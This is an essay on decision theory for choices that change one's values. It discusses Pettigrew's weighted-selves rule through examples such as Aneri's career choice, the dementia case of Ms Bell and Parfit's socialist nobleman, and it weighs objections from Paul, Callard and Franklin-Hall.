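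Suppose Aneri rates having her present values at 8 and having a police officer's values at 3. She should choose conservation by this rule. But after ten years in the police, she may rate the police officer's values at 9 and her old ones at 4. Her higher-order preferences would then have changed along with the others, and she would have to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later ones. She could appeal to her preferences about those higher-order preferences, but they may change too.

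It is also unclear why higher-order preferences should take priority. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he enjoyed Handel could make himself consistent by learning to love Handel or by giving up the snobbery behind the wish. Pettigrew sees no principled reason to prefer the first solution.

### Weighing the selves

In his own rule, the Aggregate Utility Solution, Pettigrew gives each of a person's selves a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of an outcome is then the weighted sum of the utilities that her selves in that outcome assign to it:

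U(outcome) = Σ weight of self × that self's utility for the outcome

If the person is unsure what will happen, she averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by her present credence in it. She then chooses the option with the highest average.

Let *w* be the weight Aneri gives her later self, so that her past and present selves share the remaining 1 − *w*. A police career is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*. Conservation is worth 6 whatever the weights, because all her selves would value it at 6 if she chose it.

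| Weight on her later self | Police | Conservation | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Police |

She should join the police if *w*, the weight she gives her later self, is above 0.25. If her later utility for police work were 7 instead of 18, *w* would have to be above 0.8. So a slightly better fit justifies a complete change of values only if she cares far more about her later self than about her other selves.

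The choice therefore depends on the weights. If one past, one present and one future self get equal weight, joining the police scores (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, and Aneri would join. Pettigrew objects that the same figures fit a much worse choice. Suppose a woman can either make her society somewhat less oppressive, which is worth 6 to each of her selves, or train herself to value the oppression, which is worth 2 to her past and present selves but 18 to her contented later self. Equal weights would require her to choose the training.

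His remedy is to let a person give more weight to selves whose values are close to her present ones, at least on the matters that her choice affects. She may also give more weight to selves with whom she shares more memories and beliefs, or to whom she owes something. He considers giving no weight to a self who has come to value oppression, because such values are impermissible. But then somebody has to decide which values are permissible before applying the rule, and so cannot use the rule to distinguish corruption from mere change.

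Pettigrew admits that his considerations leave much freedom in setting the weights. If Aneri could reasonably set *w* at either 0.2 or 0.3, she could reasonably choose either job. This is a weak objection when both lives are worth living, though it will disappoint anyone who wanted the theory to determine which job she should choose.

The scale is a more serious problem. Halving every number in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the later Aneri's preferences don't determine whether her figure for police work is 18 or 9. If it is 9, *w* would have to exceed about 0.57. Briggs has argued that comparing utilities is impossible even between one person's selves. If Aneri could find two outcomes that each have the same value to her at both ages, she could use them to align the scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water align Celsius with Fahrenheit. But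 she would need some reason to think that she values those outcomes the same at both ages.

A person whose weights change as she ages may also reverse her own decisions, and someone who foresees this can profit by trading with her, as Pierino's friends could with his marbles. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes her irrational. He thinks a critic would have to show that she does badly over the whole range of choices she might face, and her selves have no common measure of doing badly. This seems a fair reply, although she can still lose by such trades.

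Under this rule, predicting that they will be glad of a choice is not enough to justify a person in making it. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. One begins with a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The other begins with a pill that makes him hate both, though the chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. Whichever menu he picks, he will prefer the chocolate, but he should obviously take the one with the sorbet, because he will love what he gets. Aneri should likewise compare how much she would value police work as a police officer with how much she would value conservation as a conservation officer. She should ignore whether, as a police officer, she would be glad not to have gone into conservation. Pettigrew therefore rejects reasoning from future gladness even in everyday cases of the kind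 Harman accepts, unless the person adds further premises.

### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

Aneri may not be able to fill in the 18. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches something a person can learn only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes her point of view and her preferences. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul argues that someone facing such an experience cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining what each future would be like for her and picking the best. If she still wants to decide based on what her future would be like, she can ask only whether she values the discovery itself, which for a prospective parent means having a child in order to find out who she will become.

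*Choosing to be changed* mentions several replies to Paul. Some philosophers think ordinary decision theory can deal with this kind of ignorance much as it deals with other kinds. Others think one can learn enough from people who have had the experience. Aneri, for example, can talk to police officers. She will not learn from them exactly what the job would be like for her, but she may learn that her figure is probably above 14 or probably below 8, and that may be enough for her to decide.

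The paper accepts that Paul has found a real problem but objects to her solution. It describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work in a Syrian hospital. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need. This gives her a reason to go that does not depend on how the experience will feel. She can also give this reason to the people her decision affects, whereas a wish to find out who she will become would be a poor reason to give her patients, or a child.

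Paul allows that people can have reasons of other kinds, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Julia's commitments are a good guide for her because she expects to act on them in Syria. Aneri's commitments are a less useful guide for her. If she consults only her current ones, she will choose conservation and again leave out her later self's views.

### Learning to value something

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people often change their values on purpose, and that when they do, they are neither choosing by their present values nor gambling on new ones. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class. She does not yet love classical music, and may have to bribe herself to sit through a symphony, but she believes the music has something worth loving that she cannot yet hear. Callard calls such a person an *aspirant*. An aspirant acts for a reason she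 only partly grasps, and expects to understand it properly once she has acquired the value.

An aspirant thinks that her later self will be the better judge of music and tries to become her, so she does not regard her present and later selves as having equal claims. If the student averaged her present boredom with her future enjoyment, she would be treating the boredom as a rival opinion, although she herself regards it as a limitation.

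This makes aspiration look like learning, but the student was not necessarily mistaken before. She may never have thought that symphonies were worthless, and failing to love them is no more an error than Parfit's loss of interest in poetry. Her change could therefore be a mere change and still have taught her something. It would be a correction if she had once thought that people who admired Beethoven were pretending.

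A subjectivist can say, more modestly, that the student has a higher-order preference for loving music, as Giang has one for valuing frivolity, and that the class satisfies it. But this leaves out part of how she sees herself. If she is still bored when the class ends, she will think she failed to hear something, whereas Aneri need not think she missed anything if she leaves the police after ten years without having come to value conformity.

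Aspirants can also be wrong about what they are learning. A recruit to a cult may believe that his teacher understands something he does not, and may feel each month that he understands it better. His progress would feel much like the student's. So aspiring to a value doesn't prove that it was worth acquiring, and the aspirant still needs the kinds of evidence she would use to test any other change of mind.

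### When dementia changes what a person values

Ms Bell has fairly advanced dementia. She has been giving family heirlooms to her neighbours and friends, and enjoys it very much. Her daughter Claire knows that it used to mean a great deal to her to keep them in the family. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether the old wish still has any bearing on what is good for Ms Bell. (He leaves aside what Claire should do all things considered, which may also depend on other people's interests.)

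If Claire looks only at what satisfies her mother at each moment, she will let the giving continue. On what Franklin-Hall calls the Presentist Model, the old wish is also irrelevant. On the rival Status Model, only a person's present outlook has authority while she can still value or care about things. Once she no longer can, her former values regain their authority. Franklin-Hall finds this odd. At 85, Ms Bell still cares about pleasing people, so her old wish about the heirlooms would not count. If she had stopped caring about anything by 88, it would count again.

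He proposes that a former value keeps its authority unless the person is *answerable* for having dropped it, and she is answerable only if she can still understand why she held it. If Ms Bell had decided at 60, in good health, that the heirlooms were clutter, others could have asked her why, and her new view would have replaced the old. He says the same of someone who merely lets an ideal fade, provided she could still think about it. But if dementia has left Ms Bell unable to understand what the heirlooms meant to her, she has not revised her view of them, and the old value remains her last considered judgement. Her present pleasure in giving also counts.

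This is a difficulty for the weighted sum. Keeping the heirlooms might have the same utilities for her earlier and later selves whether she changed her mind or lost the ability to think about it, and the same weights would then give the same answer. Pettigrew's considerations for setting the weights could even shift them in the wrong direction. The more memories and values the disease destroys, the less the present Ms Bell has in common with her former self, and the less that self would count. He does not claim that his list is complete, so he could add answerability to it, but the verdict would then depend mostly on answerability.

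Franklin-Hall also thinks that weighing a person's former values alongside her current ones fails to treat them as *values*. A value involves a judgement about what is worthwhile, and a revised judgement replaces the old one. This counts against giving weight to views that a healthy person has rejected. It has less force if she owes her past self something, since people can have obligations to those whose opinions they don't share.

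Franklin-Hall suggests that Claire weigh Ms Bell's two sets of concerns by imagining her mother as she was just before the illness, watching her present life with sympathy and knowing that she is about to live it herself. Claire would then ask what this woman would want. The method gives some priority to the earlier outlook, as Franklin-Hall concedes, because only the unimpaired Ms Bell could consider both. Claire would also have to guess, though she knew her mother well. She might conclude that her mother would want the most important heirlooms kept safe and plenty of other things left on the shelves for her to give away.

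Franklin-Hall discusses an objection from the philosopher Emily Walsh, who argues that living with dementia may itself be a transformative experience in Paul's sense. On this view, Ms Bell may have discovered that giving things away is better than keeping them. Franklin-Hall agrees that Claire must consider this, but thinks it is sometimes possible to tell such a discovery from the effects of the disease. If Ms Bell could still explain why the heirlooms had mattered and why she now preferred to give them away, that would be good evidence of a discovery. Claire has less evidence of one if Ms Bell only makes a joke and changes the subject.

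### Moral convictions

Parfit tells of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Pettigrew takes the story to support giving less weight to selves with distant values, and for the same reason he thinks Fernando should commit part of his pension to charity. The more strongly the later Fernando objects, the further his values are from Fernando's present ones, and the less weight they receive.

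But suppose the nobleman could also give away half the land. His younger self values giving all, half or none of it at 10, 6 and 0, and his older self values these options at 0, 6 and 10. With equal weights the averages are 5, 6 and 5, so he should give away half. Neither self believes this, because the younger thinks the land belongs to the people who farm it and the older thinks it belongs to his family, so each thinks half of it would go to the wrong people. Parfit objects to treating convictions as preferences for this reason, and choosing better weights does not answer his objection.

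If the younger self has a weight of 0.8, the totals become 8, 6 and 2, and the nobleman gives away everything. Many readers will like that answer, but the same weights imply that a young man who sees nothing wrong with keeping his estate, and learns that he will become a socialist, should keep all the land because his future convictions are so unlike his present ones. If the peasants do have a right to the land, the distance between his two views shows how badly mistaken he is now, and is hardly a reason to ignore the later one.

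A defender of the weighted sum could say that a compromise need not express anybody's belief. Citizens who disagree about justice often accept a law that none of them thinks ideal, because they have to live together, and a person's selves have to share a life. That is a reasonable way to settle differences in taste, such as how to furnish a house. But the nobleman's choice also affects the peasants, and what he owes them does not depend on how he divides his concern among his own selves. Aneri can compromise with her later self over a career because the choice mainly affects her own life. If Mara expects to change her mind about meat, she could agree with her later self to eat pork only at Christmas, but that agreement would also affect the pigs.
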